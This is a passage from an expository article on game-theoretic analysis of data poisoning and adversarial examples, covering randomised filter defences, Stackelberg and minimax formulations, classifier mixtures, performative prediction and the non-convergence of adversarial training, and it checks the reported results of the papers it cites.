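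The defender must make all distances in this interval equally good for the attacker. A point at r does damage r if it survives, so r times the probability of survival must be constant. The filter should therefore let a point at r through with probability 1/(er), which falls from 1 at r = 1/e to 1/e at r = 1. To do this, the defender leaves the filter off with probability 1/e and otherwise draws a radius between 1/e and 1 with density 1/(eθ²).

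We can check both strategies:

- **Against the attacker's mixture**, a radius θ of at least 1/e lets in average damage of θ − 1/e and costs 1 − θ in genuine data. The sum is 1 − 1/e, whatever θ is. A radius below 1/e stops all poisoned points but costs more than 1 − 1/e.
- **Against the defender's mixture**, a point at a distance r of at least 1/e does average damage of r × 1/(er) = 1/e. The average radius is 2/e, so the defender also loses 1 − 2/e in genuine data. The sum is again 1 − 1/e. A point closer than 1/e always survives but does less damage.

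Neither player can gain by deviating, which shows directly, without an existence theorem, that the pair is an equilibrium. The value of the game is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632.

Pure strategies give both players much weaker guarantees. If the defender fixes a radius θ and the attacker knows it, the attacker can put the point on the boundary and get θ + 1 − θ = 1. Every fixed filter therefore guarantees only that the defender loses no more than 1. An attacker who picks a single distance can guarantee at most 0.5, by choosing r = 1/2.

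At equilibrium, the defender's loss is about 0.632, of which 0.368 comes from poisoning and 0.264 from discarded genuine data. The filter catches the poisoned point only 37% of the time.

*Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2008) studies mathematically the same problem in a quite different setting. A seller who knows only the range of a buyer's possible valuations sets a price to minimise regret, the profit missed through not knowing the valuation. If r is the price and θ is the valuation, a sale takes place when r ≤ θ, and the seller's regret is 1 minus the attacker's payoff. The seller randomises over prices bounded away from zero, just as the attacker never puts the point closer than 1/e.

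### When randomising helps most

The example weights poisoning and filtering equally. More generally, suppose a point at r does damage ar and a filter of radius θ adds c(1 − θ) to the learner's loss, where a and c are positive. The same calculation then gives a game value of c(1 − e^(−a/c)), and both players randomise over the interval from e^(−a/c) to 1.

With the best fixed filter, the defender loses the smaller of a and c, because they can either tolerate the attack or discard everything. With c = 1 and a = 0.2, randomising lowers the guaranteed loss only from 0.2 to 0.181, and the defender leaves the filter off 82% of the time. With c = 1 and a = 3, the loss falls from 1 to 0.950. Randomising helps most when a = c, as in the solved example.

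The defender can get most of this benefit without using a whole interval of radii. With n radii, the best guaranteed loss in the original example is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ.

This gives 1 for a single radius, 0.75 for two, 0.704 for three and 0.672 for five. With two radii, the defender sets the radius to 1/2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the filter off. With three, the defender uses radii of 4/9, 2/3 and 1 with probabilities 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9. Adding a second radius provides about two thirds of the possible improvement.

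Restricting both players to a finite grid also gives an approximation. The finite-grid proof of Glicksberg's theorem does not apply here, because small moves can have large effects, but Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions ensure that equilibria on finer and finer grids can converge only to equilibria of the original game. The value is 0.662 on a grid of distances from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and 0.635 with steps of 0.01.

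A solution computed on a coarse grid can still overstate the attacker's guarantee. In the ten-step game, the attacker's strategy guarantees 0.662 as long as the defender chooses a radius on the grid. A defender who can set the radius just below a grid point removes all the poisoned points there and gives up almost nothing, which lowers the guarantee to 0.562. The defender's guarantee holds even if the attacker leaves the grid, because points between two grid distances do less damage than points at the next one out and are just as likely to be removed.

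### The test on Spambase

Ou and Samavi ran their test on Spambase, the collection of 4,601 emails. They trained a support vector machine on 3,220 of the emails and tested it on the other 1,381. The attacker controlled 20% of the training data.

They first measured accuracy under fixed filters of different strengths, with the attacker placing all points near the boundary, and used the results to estimate E and Γ. Their algorithm then searches for a given number of radii, with probabilities that make all of them equally attractive to the attacker. As in the solved example, the damage at a radius times the probability of surviving there must be the same for all of these radii.

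The results were as follows, with each filter described by the share of the data it removes. The figure for the best fixed filter comes from Ou's thesis.

| Defence | Filter strengths | Probabilities | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed filter | 20% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Two radii | 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| Three radii | 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

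With four or five radii, accuracy stayed about the same but the computation took much longer. This resembles the diminishing returns in the solved example, though accuracy on Spambase may not follow the same formula.

The improvement from a fixed filter to three radii is 1.3 percentage points, or about 18 of the 1,381 test emails. The difference between two and three radii is about 7 emails. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports repeated runs for this experiment, so it is hard to say how much of the smaller difference is due to chance.

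The computed probabilities also fit the theory poorly. In the two-radius mixture, a poisoned point at the 15.7% boundary survives both filters, while a point at the 5.8% boundary survives only the weaker one, which is used with probability 51.2%. For the two points to be equally attractive to the attacker, damage at 15.7% must be 0.512 times the damage at 5.8%. For the three-radius mixture, the same reasoning gives factors of 0.50 at 9.4% and 0.33 at 16.3%.

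But damage should fall as the filter gets stronger, so it should be higher at 9.4% than at 15.7%. A drop of a third between 15.7% and 16.3% would also be odd. The two mixtures can't both be exact solutions for the same damage function. The almost equal probabilities in the three-radius mixture might mean that the algorithm stopped early, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

Ou and Samavi also acknowledge that they estimated E and Γ from experiments with fixed filters and then assumed that the estimates still hold when the defender randomises. The attack in the final test is optimal only under their model, which treats any placement of points on the boundaries in the mixture as equally good. An attacker who found a better combination would push accuracy below the reported figure.

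### Other filters

Ou's thesis applies the same game to three more filters. Each gives every point a score and removes those above a threshold, so the score takes the place of distance from the centre:

- The loss filter uses how badly a separately trained classifier handles the point.
- The PCA filter, named after principal component analysis, fits an ellipsoid to the data. It is stricter in directions in which genuine points vary little.
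- Curie groups the data into clusters and penalises points whose labels differ from those of others in the same cluster.

The thesis adds a second data set, MNIST-17, made up of images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and a setting in which the learner retrains as new data arrive. The defender starts with clean data and uses them to set up the filter, so the attacker can't shift the centre or distort the scores for any filter except Curie. A combined score subtracts 0.2 percentage points from accuracy for every 1% of genuine points removed.

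For the original distance filter and the PCA filter, Ou reports these percentages in the retraining setting:

| Filter and data | Fixed: accuracy | Fixed: removed | Fixed: score | Mixed: accuracy | Mixed: removed | Mixed: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, Spambase | 83.5 | 8.7 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 0.89 | 82.6 |
| Distance, MNIST-17 | 91.5 | 0.02 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 10.6 | 91.8 |
| PCA, Spambase | 88.8 | 8.7 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 5.0 | 86.3 |
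| PCA, MNIST-17 | 99.5 | 19.9 | 95.5 | 98.9 | 14.6 | 96.0 |

The mixed strategy scores higher than the best fixed filter in every row, but its accuracy is lower in three of the four. In those three rows its score is higher because it keeps more genuine data, so the result depends on the chosen penalty of 0.2.

Two of the scores also do not follow from the other figures. For the distance filter on MNIST-17, the mixture's score should be 92.8 − 0.2 × 10.6, or about 90.7, below the fixed filter's 91.5. For the PCA filter on Spambase, the fixed filter's score should be about 87.1, above the mixture's 86.3. Either the removal rates or the scores are wrong, so only the first and last rows clearly support the mixed strategy.

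The algorithm sometimes recommended a single fixed filter. It did so with the loss filter on both data sets, with Curie on MNIST-17, and with the PCA filter on MNIST-17 when the defender had no clean data to start from. In the PCA case, removing even a large share of the data barely reduced accuracy without an attack, and at a strength of 30% the attacker gained almost nothing. When filtering reduces accuracy this little, a pure equilibrium, or something very close to one, can exist. The 2019 paper calls this exception very uncommon, but it seems to matter for some filters.

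Randomising does not help a filter whose score fails to distinguish poisoned points from genuine ones. Against Curie, an attacker can give the poisoned points identical labels and place them close enough together to form their own cluster. They then get low scores even if they lie far from the genuine data, and Ou notes that no choice of threshold or label penalty will separate them from it.

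## Who moves first, and what randomisation changes

In the filter game, neither player sees the other's choice. Ou and Samavi justify this by arguing that the attacker will not know the radius in advance and the defender is unaware of the attack. But poisoning usually happens in a definite order. Someone fixes a training procedure, the attacker plants data, and the procedure then runs on the poisoned data.

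In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower responds optimally, and the leader could not get a higher payoff from any other choice, given how the follower would respond to it.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Let D₀ be the clean training data, D the points that the attacker adds, and w(D) the parameters that training produces. The attacker's problem is to

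- maximise A(w(D)) over all permitted D,
- where w(D) minimises the training loss ℓ(w, D₀ ∪ D) over all w.

Here, A measures the damage, for example as the number of errors on separate validation data. The problem has two levels because the attacker's optimisation contains the learner's. Ou and Samavi describe this formulation in their account of earlier attacks and add that an attacker who can't see D₀ can solve the problem for a similar data set and plant the resulting points. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) presents the same problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first and may add only a small amount of data to an unaltered training set.

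When the attacker moves first, the learner's parameters change with the data, and the attacker poisons the data to cause that change. At a Nash equilibrium, the attacker instead compares data sets with the parameters held fixed.

The game with product ratings shows the effect of the order. The learner publishes a score w, the attacker chooses the value d of a tenth of the ratings, and the attacker's payoff is d − (d − w)². If the learner moves first, the attacker responds with d = w + 0.5, and the learner's average squared error is 0.9(w − 0.2)² + 0.025, which is lowest at w = 0.2. If the attacker moves first, the learner responds with w = 0.18 + 0.1d, and the attacker does best with d ≈ 0.817. (The errors again leave out the spread of the genuine ratings.)

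| Order | Score | Attacker's ratings | Learner's error | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner first | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.0250 | 0.450 |
| Simultaneous | 0.256 | 0.756 | 0.0278 | 0.506 |
| Attacker first | 0.262 | 0.817 | 0.0343 | 0.509 |

In this game, each player does best by moving first. More generally, if the follower always has exactly one best response, a leader can commit to its choice from any pure Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game and do at least as well as it would at that equilibrium. But in a zero-sum game, moving first is never better than moving second.

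The learner benefits from moving first only if it sticks to its score after the ratings arrive, because an attacker who expects the learner to revise the score will not treat it as final.

In practice, a learner commits to a procedure more often than to particular parameters. For example, it may choose a filter before any data arrive. The attacker, who knows the procedure, then chooses the data, and the procedure computes the parameters from them. The attacker therefore moves after the learner has chosen the procedure but before the parameters are computed.

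### When the first mover has a best choice

Proving that a Nash equilibrium exists requires a fixed point, because each player's choice must be a best response to the other's, whereas a leader only has to maximise one function. Let u(x, y) be the leader's payoff and r(x) the follower's response to x. Suppose the strategy sets are compact, the payoffs are jointly continuous, and the follower always has exactly one best response. By Berge's theorem, r has a closed graph. Since r is also single-valued and maps into a compact set, it is continuous. The leader's payoff u(x, r(x)) is therefore a continuous function on a compact set, so it has a maximum. This argument doesn't require convexity or randomised strategies.

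This applies to the attack on HodgeRank. With the penalty on large scores, the ranker's loss is strictly convex, so every data set produces exactly one list of scores. A best attack exists if the attacker chooses the proportions of the different comparisons and has a continuous payoff, such as the desired candidate's lead minus a penalty for tampering. Such an attack is closer to what an attacker needs than the mixed Nash equilibrium in Ma and colleagues' Theorem 1, though it may still fail to put the candidate first.

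The leader may have no optimal move when the follower is indifferent between two replies. Suppose the attacker moves first and supplies a batch of data, a share x of which is genuine. The learner then either uses the batch (y = 1) or rejects it (y = 0). The attacker's payoff is y(1 − x) and the learner's is (x − ½)y. The learner rejects the batch if x is below ½ and uses it if x is above. At x = ½ the learner is indifferent, because both options give it a payoff of zero.

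With x = 0.51 the attacker earns 0.49, and with x = 0.501 it earns 0.499. The payoff approaches ½ as x falls towards ½, but the attacker earns exactly ½ only if x = ½ and the learner still uses the batch. If the learner rejects the batch in a tie, the attacker earns 0 at x = ½ and has no best choice. For this reason, some definitions assume that the follower breaks ties in favour of the leader, here the attacker. An attacker who doesn't want to rely on this assumption can choose x slightly above ½ and lose almost nothing.

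If the players move simultaneously, the attacker earns 0 at every Nash equilibrium. If the learner used the batch with any positive probability, the attacker would supply no genuine data, and the learner would then reject the batch. The attacker benefits when the learner sees x before deciding, because only then does a better batch make acceptance more likely.

Ties can also arise in training. Two neural networks may fit the poisoned training set equally well but make different errors on clean data. The damage then depends on which network the training procedure finds, so the two-level problem is incomplete unless it specifies which one is selected.

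In a zero-sum game, two responses that give the follower the same payoff also give the leader the same payoff, so it doesn't matter how the follower breaks ties. A Stackelberg equilibrium in pure strategies therefore exists whenever the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous.

### Stackelberg prediction games

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer introduced a sequential counterpart to the simultaneous prediction games, which *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) summarises. The learner commits to a model first. A data provider then changes the data in its own interest, which need not be the opposite of the learner's. The learner therefore chooses its model to minimise its loss on the altered data, expecting the provider to respond optimally.

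This order suits a finished model that an attacker can inspect or probe. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) assumes the same order for regression, with an adversary who observes the learner's weights and then alters the data to which the learner will apply the model.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) studies a linear learner with squared losses. The provider starts with features x and wants the prediction to be close to a target z, but also wants the altered features x̂ to stay close to x. Suppose the provider minimises

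(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖², with γ > 0.

The only solution is

x̂ = x + (z − w·x)w/(γ + ‖w‖²).

The learner's prediction then becomes

(γ w·x + ‖w‖² z)/(γ + ‖w‖²),

which is a weighted average of the honest prediction w·x and the provider's target z. Larger weights make the prediction easier to manipulate, so a learner who anticipates the provider has a reason to keep them small.

The response is unique and continuous in w, so the learner has an optimal choice if its weights come from a closed, bounded set. Without a bound, an optimum may not exist. For example, let x = 0 and γ = 1, and let the true value and the provider's target both be 1. The prediction is then w²/(1 + w²), which approaches 1 as w grows but never reaches it, so the learner can always reduce the error by choosing a larger weight.

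Even if an optimum exists, it may be hard to find. The learner's problem is not convex and, according to *Low-Complexity Algorithm*, is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

### The minimax theorem

Let ℓ(w, D) be the learner's loss and the attacker's gain in a zero-sum game. If both use pure strategies, the loss is min_w max_D ℓ(w, D) when the learner moves first and max_D min_w ℓ(w, D) when the attacker does. The first number is never smaller than the second, because for any w and D,

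max_D′ ℓ(w, D′) ≥ ℓ(w, D) ≥ min_w′ ℓ(w′, D).

Moving second is therefore at least as good as moving first. In the game with crude and discreet points, the defender loses 6 when moving first and 4 when moving second.

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two numbers are equal. Von Neumann proved the first in 1928, for finite games with mixed strategies. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, use a more general version by Fan. In the terms of this game, it requires the following:

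- The learner's strategy set is convex, and the attacker's is convex and compact.
- The loss is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the attacker's.
- For each choice by the learner, the loss is upper semicontinuous in the attacker's choice. This means that as attacks converge to a limit, the loss may jump up at the limit but not down.

The attacker then has an exact optimum. The learner's set need not be compact, so the learner may only get arbitrarily close to the best loss. If the learner also has an optimum, the two optimal choices form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if a zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium, the two numbers are equal.

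Mixed strategies provide the convexity, as in Glicksberg's theorem. Sometimes only one player has to randomise. In the game with damage |x − y|, a defender who moves first can choose 1/2, but an attacker who moves first has to randomise, because the defender would match any fixed x. In the solved filter game, both players have to randomise.

The order of moves is irrelevant only if the second player sees the first player's probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the defender announces that the filter will be on with probability 2/3, the attacker can still gain no more than 5⅓ on average. But an attacker who also learns whether the filter is on will use discreet points when it is on and crude points when it is off. The defender then loses 6 × 2/3 + 12 × 1/3 = 8 on average, more than the 6 it would lose by always filtering.

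In the two-level problem, the learner trains on the data the attacker actually planted. Randomising then does not help the attacker, because the average damage from several data sets is no higher than the damage from the most harmful one.

The theorem also requires the game to be zero-sum. In the rating game, which is not zero-sum, each player's payoff is concave in that player's own choice, but the order of moves still matters.

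### Games over perturbed distributions

Meunier and colleagues apply the theorem to evasion. The learner draws a classifier at random from a mixture μ. The attacker can move each input by at most a distance ε but can't change its label. The attacker can also move identical inputs differently, for example half the copies of a message one way and half the other. The attacker therefore chooses a new distribution Q of labelled inputs, obtained from the original distribution P.

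A small example shows why both players may need to randomise. Half the data lie at 0 with label −1, and a quarter lie at each of −1 and 1 with label +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only for points to the left of −½, and the other only for points to the right of ½. Each misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attack and all of the data under the best attack.

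If the learner picks one of the two classifiers at random with equal probability, the error rate under attack falls from 1 to ¾. The attacker can still make both classifiers misclassify every point labelled +1 by moving it to 0. But the attacker can make only one classifier misclassify a point that starts at 0, and which one depends on the direction the point is moved. If the attacker always moves these points to the right, the learner can switch to the first classifier and reduce the error rate to ½. The attacker can prevent this by moving half of them left and half right, which gives an equilibrium with an error rate of ¾.

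Mixing helps here only because the learner is restricted to two classifiers. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error rate of only ½ whatever the attacker does, so a learner who could use it would have no reason to mix the other two.

For the general theorem, Meunier and colleagues assume that the loss is bounded and that, for each classifier, it is upper semicontinuous in the input. Closed balls in the input space must also be compact, as they are in any finite-dimensional space. The proof then has three steps:

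1. The permitted distributions Q form a convex set that is compact under weak convergence.
2. The average loss is linear in both μ and Q, and upper semicontinuous in Q.
3. By Fan's theorem, the lowest loss that a randomising learner can guarantee, or at least approach, equals the highest that the attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier.

Unlike Glicksberg's theorem, the assumptions cover error counts, provided that a score exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error. If a sequence of misclassified inputs converges, its limit is then also misclassified. The loss therefore takes the higher value wherever it jumps, so the attacker can attain the worst case.

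For any tolerance δ > 0, the theorem gives an approximate equilibrium in which the attacker's choice is exactly optimal and the learner's guaranteed loss is within δ of the best possible. Meunier and colleagues obtain an exact equilibrium if the set of classifier parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in them, so that it cannot jump up at a limit. A continuous loss on a closed, bounded set of network weights satisfies both conditions. The error count is generally not lower semicontinuous, because a correct score can approach zero as the weights converge and become an error in the limit. With finitely many classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists even for error counts, since the guaranteed loss changes continuously with the probabilities in the mixture.

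Randomising does not always help the learner. If the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameters form a convex set, a single classifier closes the gap. Meunier and colleagues consider this result of limited use, because earlier work showed that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error count under attack. A single classifier is also enough if examples with different labels are always more than 2ε apart. After any permitted move, an input is still closer to an example with its own label than to any example with a different label, so a classifier that chooses the label of the nearest example makes no errors.

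The theorem also holds for other compact sets of distributions Q that limit the transport cost from P to Q. It could apply to an attacker who changes a training distribution, but only if the learner's loss is measured on the changed data. A learner whose data are poisoned usually cares about its loss on clean data. In that case the game is not zero-sum over Q, and the minimax theorem does not show that the order of moves is irrelevant.

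### Computing a mixture of classifiers

Meunier and colleagues use a simple algorithm to search for the best probabilities for mixing L given classifiers. In each round, it finds a nearly optimal attack on the current mixture and measures each classifier's loss under that attack. It then shifts probability away from the classifiers that do badly, by subtracting a multiple of the losses from the probabilities and replacing the result with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

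After T rounds, the best mixture of the L classifiers so far is within 2δ + 2M√(L/T) of the optimum, where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the error in finding the attacks. With four classifiers, M = 1 and δ = 0, the gap is at most 0.01 after 160,000 rounds. But finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, even if all the classifiers are linear.

Meunier and colleagues therefore also use a version that replaces the worst attack with a smooth average over sampled attacks, weighted towards the more damaging ones. A parameter α controls the smoothing, and the approximation approaches the original problem as α goes to zero. But their bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^(M/α). In the image experiments they set α to 0.001, so with M = 1 the factor would be e¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful for those results.

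In a test with artificial data, a mixture of ten random linear classifiers was strictly better than the best single classifier when the attacker could move points by more than 2. One class was centred on the origin, and the other was split between two clusters three units away on either side.

They then trained mixtures of neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a heuristic that alternates between updating the networks and the probabilities. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The mixtures classified over 1% more images correctly under attack than a single network with standard adversarial training, and lost no additional accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve with four.

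The comparison uses the better of two runs for each setting, and Meunier and colleagues say that the amount of computation the experiments require makes precise conclusions difficult. The choice of attack also affects the results. Under a 20-step attack, the mixture of five networks appeared most robust at the end of training. Under a stronger 100-step attack, its accuracy was 45.3% at the end, compared with 47.6% about halfway through.

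Another approach restricts both players to known methods. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) builds a finite zero-sum game from a list of existing attacks and defences. Linear programming can then find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time, but the guarantee covers only the attacks on the list.

### A gradient attack and random noise

A proof from 2020 shows that an attack called the Fast Gradient Method and a defence called randomised smoothing form an exact Nash equilibrium if the decision boundary of a binary classifier is locally linear. The Fast Gradient Method moves the input a fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input before classifying it.

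Linearity helps on the attacker's side because, if the score is w·x + b, noise shifts the score without changing the direction that lowers it fastest. Moving the input in that direction is therefore a best response to every distribution of noise. If the boundary is curved, the best direction can depend on the noise, and the attacker may have to compromise. The proof also shows that smoothing is a best response to the gradient attack, which completes the equilibrium. The equilibrium defence can be approximated from a finite sample.

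### Three games with a network of fixed structure

In a mixed equilibrium, the learner may have to keep many networks and draw one at random. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) instead considers a single network of fixed width and depth, with every weight between −E and E. The attacker can move each training input by at most ε, and the payoff is the average loss on the altered inputs.

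They compare three orders of moves for a finite data set:

- **The network first.** The learner chooses weights that minimise the loss under the worst attack, which is adversarial training. The attacker then responds to these weights.
- **The attacker first.** The attacker chooses altered data on which even the best network of this structure has a high loss. The learner then fits a network to them.
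- **Both at once.** Each player chooses without seeing the other's move.

The strategy sets are compact and the loss is continuous, so both sequential games have Stackelberg equilibria in pure strategies. The simultaneous game has a mixed equilibrium by Glicksberg's theorem, but may have no pure one. The loss at equilibrium is highest when the network moves first and lowest when the attacker does, with the simultaneous game in between.

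Gao and colleagues show with a small zero-sum game that all three can differ. The learner chooses a row and wants a low payoff, and the attacker chooses a column. With their parameter a set to ½, the payoffs are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | −½ |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 0 |

If the learner moves first, the attacker can always respond with a column that gives a payoff of 0. If the attacker moves first, its best choice is column 2, and the learner responds with row 1, which gives a payoff of −½. In the simultaneous game, the learner plays row 1 with probability 2/3, the attacker plays column 1 with probability 1/3, and the average payoff is −⅓.

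The learner could also get −⅓ when moving first by committing to these probabilities. The disadvantage of moving first therefore comes from having to commit to a single network. Gao and colleagues accept this restriction because it matches how people use neural networks, and they leave practical ways of using mixed strategies to future work.

They also claim that adversarial training with a particular loss gives the highest possible accuracy under attack for networks of the chosen structure. The loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score, so it is negative when the classification is correct. Their proof assumes that the network with the lowest average loss also makes the fewest errors, but the lowest average loss does not guarantee this.

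Suppose two examples labelled +1 lie at x = 1 and one labelled −1 lies at x = 0. A linear classifier has the score wx + b, with w and b between −1 and 1, and the attacker can move each point by 0.1. With w = 1 and b = −0.5, the classifier gets all three right under any attack. But the average loss is lowest at w = b = 1, where the classifier wrongly labels the third example +1, because the large margins on the first two outweigh the error. Adversarial training with this loss still gives a Stackelberg equilibrium for the loss, but not necessarily for accuracy.

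Even when a best network exists, it may not be the only one. Gao and colleagues took a network trained for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and retrained it for accuracy on unaltered images, changing its parameters by at most 3%. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, while its accuracy under attack stayed at about 40.1%. A learner who cares about both can therefore choose between almost equally robust networks by comparing their accuracy on unaltered images.

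When the attacker moves first, the game has the same order of play as poisoning, but the attacker has a different aim. The attacker in this game wants data that no network of the given structure can fit well. A poisoner may be happy for the network to fit the planted data perfectly, as long as it makes the desired errors on clean data.

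## Computing an equilibrium, and whether retraining reaches it

Suppose a learner publishes a single parameter θ between −2 and 2, fitted as the average of its data. The attacker responds by shifting the data until their average is 1 − aθ, where a measures how strongly the attacker reacts. Retraining then sets θ to 1 − aθ, clipped to stay between −2 and 2. The fixed point is θ = 1/(1 + a).

With a = 0.5 the fixed point is 2/3. Starting from 0, retraining gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and each round halves the distance to 2/3. With a = 2 the fixed point is 1/3, and a learner who started there would stay there. But starting from 0, retraining gives 1, then −1, and then alternates between 2 and −2 forever. Each round doubles the distance to 1/3 until the limits at −2 and 2 take effect.

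Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point in both cases, but convergence depends on the contraction condition in Banach's theorem. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between two values by at most a, so the map is a contraction if a is below 1. At a = 1, the process already alternates between 0 and 1.

Other procedures can still reach the fixed point when a = 2. If the learner moves only a quarter of the way towards the retrained value each time, its model goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.313 and 0.328, and converges to 1/3. If the learner instead retrains on all the data collected so far, in equal batches, its model goes from 0 to 1, 0 and 1/3, and then stays at 1/3.

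### When a model changes its own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study retraining in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The framework also covers hostile reactions, such as an attacker adapting to a deployed filter.

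Let D(θ) be the data distribution after the learner deploys the model θ. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), so it is a fixed point of retraining. This setup assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, which rules out an attacker who gets better with practice.

The convergence theorem uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity s limits the reaction. If two models are a distance 1 apart, their distributions are at most s apart in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
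- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data.
- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most ρ = sβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. With the loss ½(θ − z)², where z is a data point, the example above has β = γ = 1 and s = a, so the theorem gives exactly the condition a < 1. With ρ = 0.9, about 46 rounds are enough to reduce the distance to the stable model a hundredfold.

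If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining may fail to converge, however weakly the outcome reacts to the model. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals sθ, where s > 0 is the strength of the reaction. Retraining moves any positive θ to −1 and any negative θ to 1, so it alternates between −1 and 1 from every start except 0, the only stable model.

If the reaction is discontinuous, there may be no stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, every outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if θ is lower, and the learner minimises squared error. Retraining therefore always moves θ to the other side of ½. If the reaction is continuous, a stable model exists by the earlier argument from Kakutani's theorem for a hypothesis that need not change, but retraining may not find it.

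As in the game with product ratings, a stable model need not be the one with the lowest loss once the data have reacted. The distance between these two models is at most 2Ls/γ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. If the reaction is weak, a learner who only retrains therefore ends up close to the model it would have chosen by anticipating the reaction.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation with data on 18,357 borrowers. The simulated applicants could change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged in a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly to the model, and failed to converge when they reacted strongly. A version that took a single gradient step per round also converged for weak reactions. None of the tested settings met the condition of that version's convergence theorem, so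 that condition is stricter than some problems require.

Retraining can converge over a wider range when the learner also uses older data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves this for a learner that trains on data from the last two models. Using a related measure of sensitivity, it guarantees convergence for a factor of up to about 1.15, compared with 1 when the learner uses only the latest data. In the one-dimensional example with a = 1.5, ordinary retraining from 0 ends in a cycle, but retraining on the last two batches converges to the fixed point, 0.4.

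### Adversarial training that never settles

Adversarial training resembles retraining, except that the learner itself computes an attack on its current model before each round of fitting. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a zero-sum game with a pure equilibrium.

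In their model, each example has a label y of +1 or −1. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The attacker can change each feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relationship with the label. The learner minimises the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, plus a penalty on large weights.

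Suppose a feature's average for examples labelled +1 is μᵢ = 0.01, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the average to −0.01. The feature now indicates the wrong label, so the learner makes its weight negative or zero. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the average to 0.03 instead, and the learner makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues show that if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty is strong enough, these weights do not shrink to zero, so the classifier never converges.

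At equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly μᵢ, so its average becomes zero for both labels. The learner gains nothing from such a feature and gives it zero weight. The attacker is then indifferent about how to change it, so shifting it by μᵢ is a best response even though a larger shift is permitted. For robust features, the attacker makes the largest permitted change. Every equilibrium has this same classifier, though the attacker's strategy can vary.

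The alternating process misses this equilibrium because the attacker always makes the largest change, even when a smaller one would be just as good at equilibrium. The learner can avoid this problem by anticipating the attack. For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst attack lowers the score for the correct label by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The learner can therefore include this term in the loss and solve an ordinary minimisation problem. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training and prove that it also gives non-robust features zero weight.

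One experiment compared alternating training with optimal adversarial training on artificial data with 10,000 training examples. One robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features each had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, with ε = 0.02. Alternating training classified 100% of the unaltered test examples correctly and none under attack. Optimal adversarial training classified 70% correctly in both cases. The non-robust features together identify the label almost perfectly, so the robust classifier is 30 percentage points less accurate when nobody attacks.

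A second test used handwritten 0s and 1s, with 8,000 training images. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to about a quarter of its range, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 80% for optimal adversarial training and 20% for the alternating method. The alternating method's weights also changed almost three times as much per round. With a limit of half the range, both methods were 0% accurate.

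With one gradient step between attacks, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training under attack by 10 percentage points, and a third by almost 20. The theorem assumes that the learner fully refits the model to each attack, so it doesn't apply directly to training that updates the attack after every small step.

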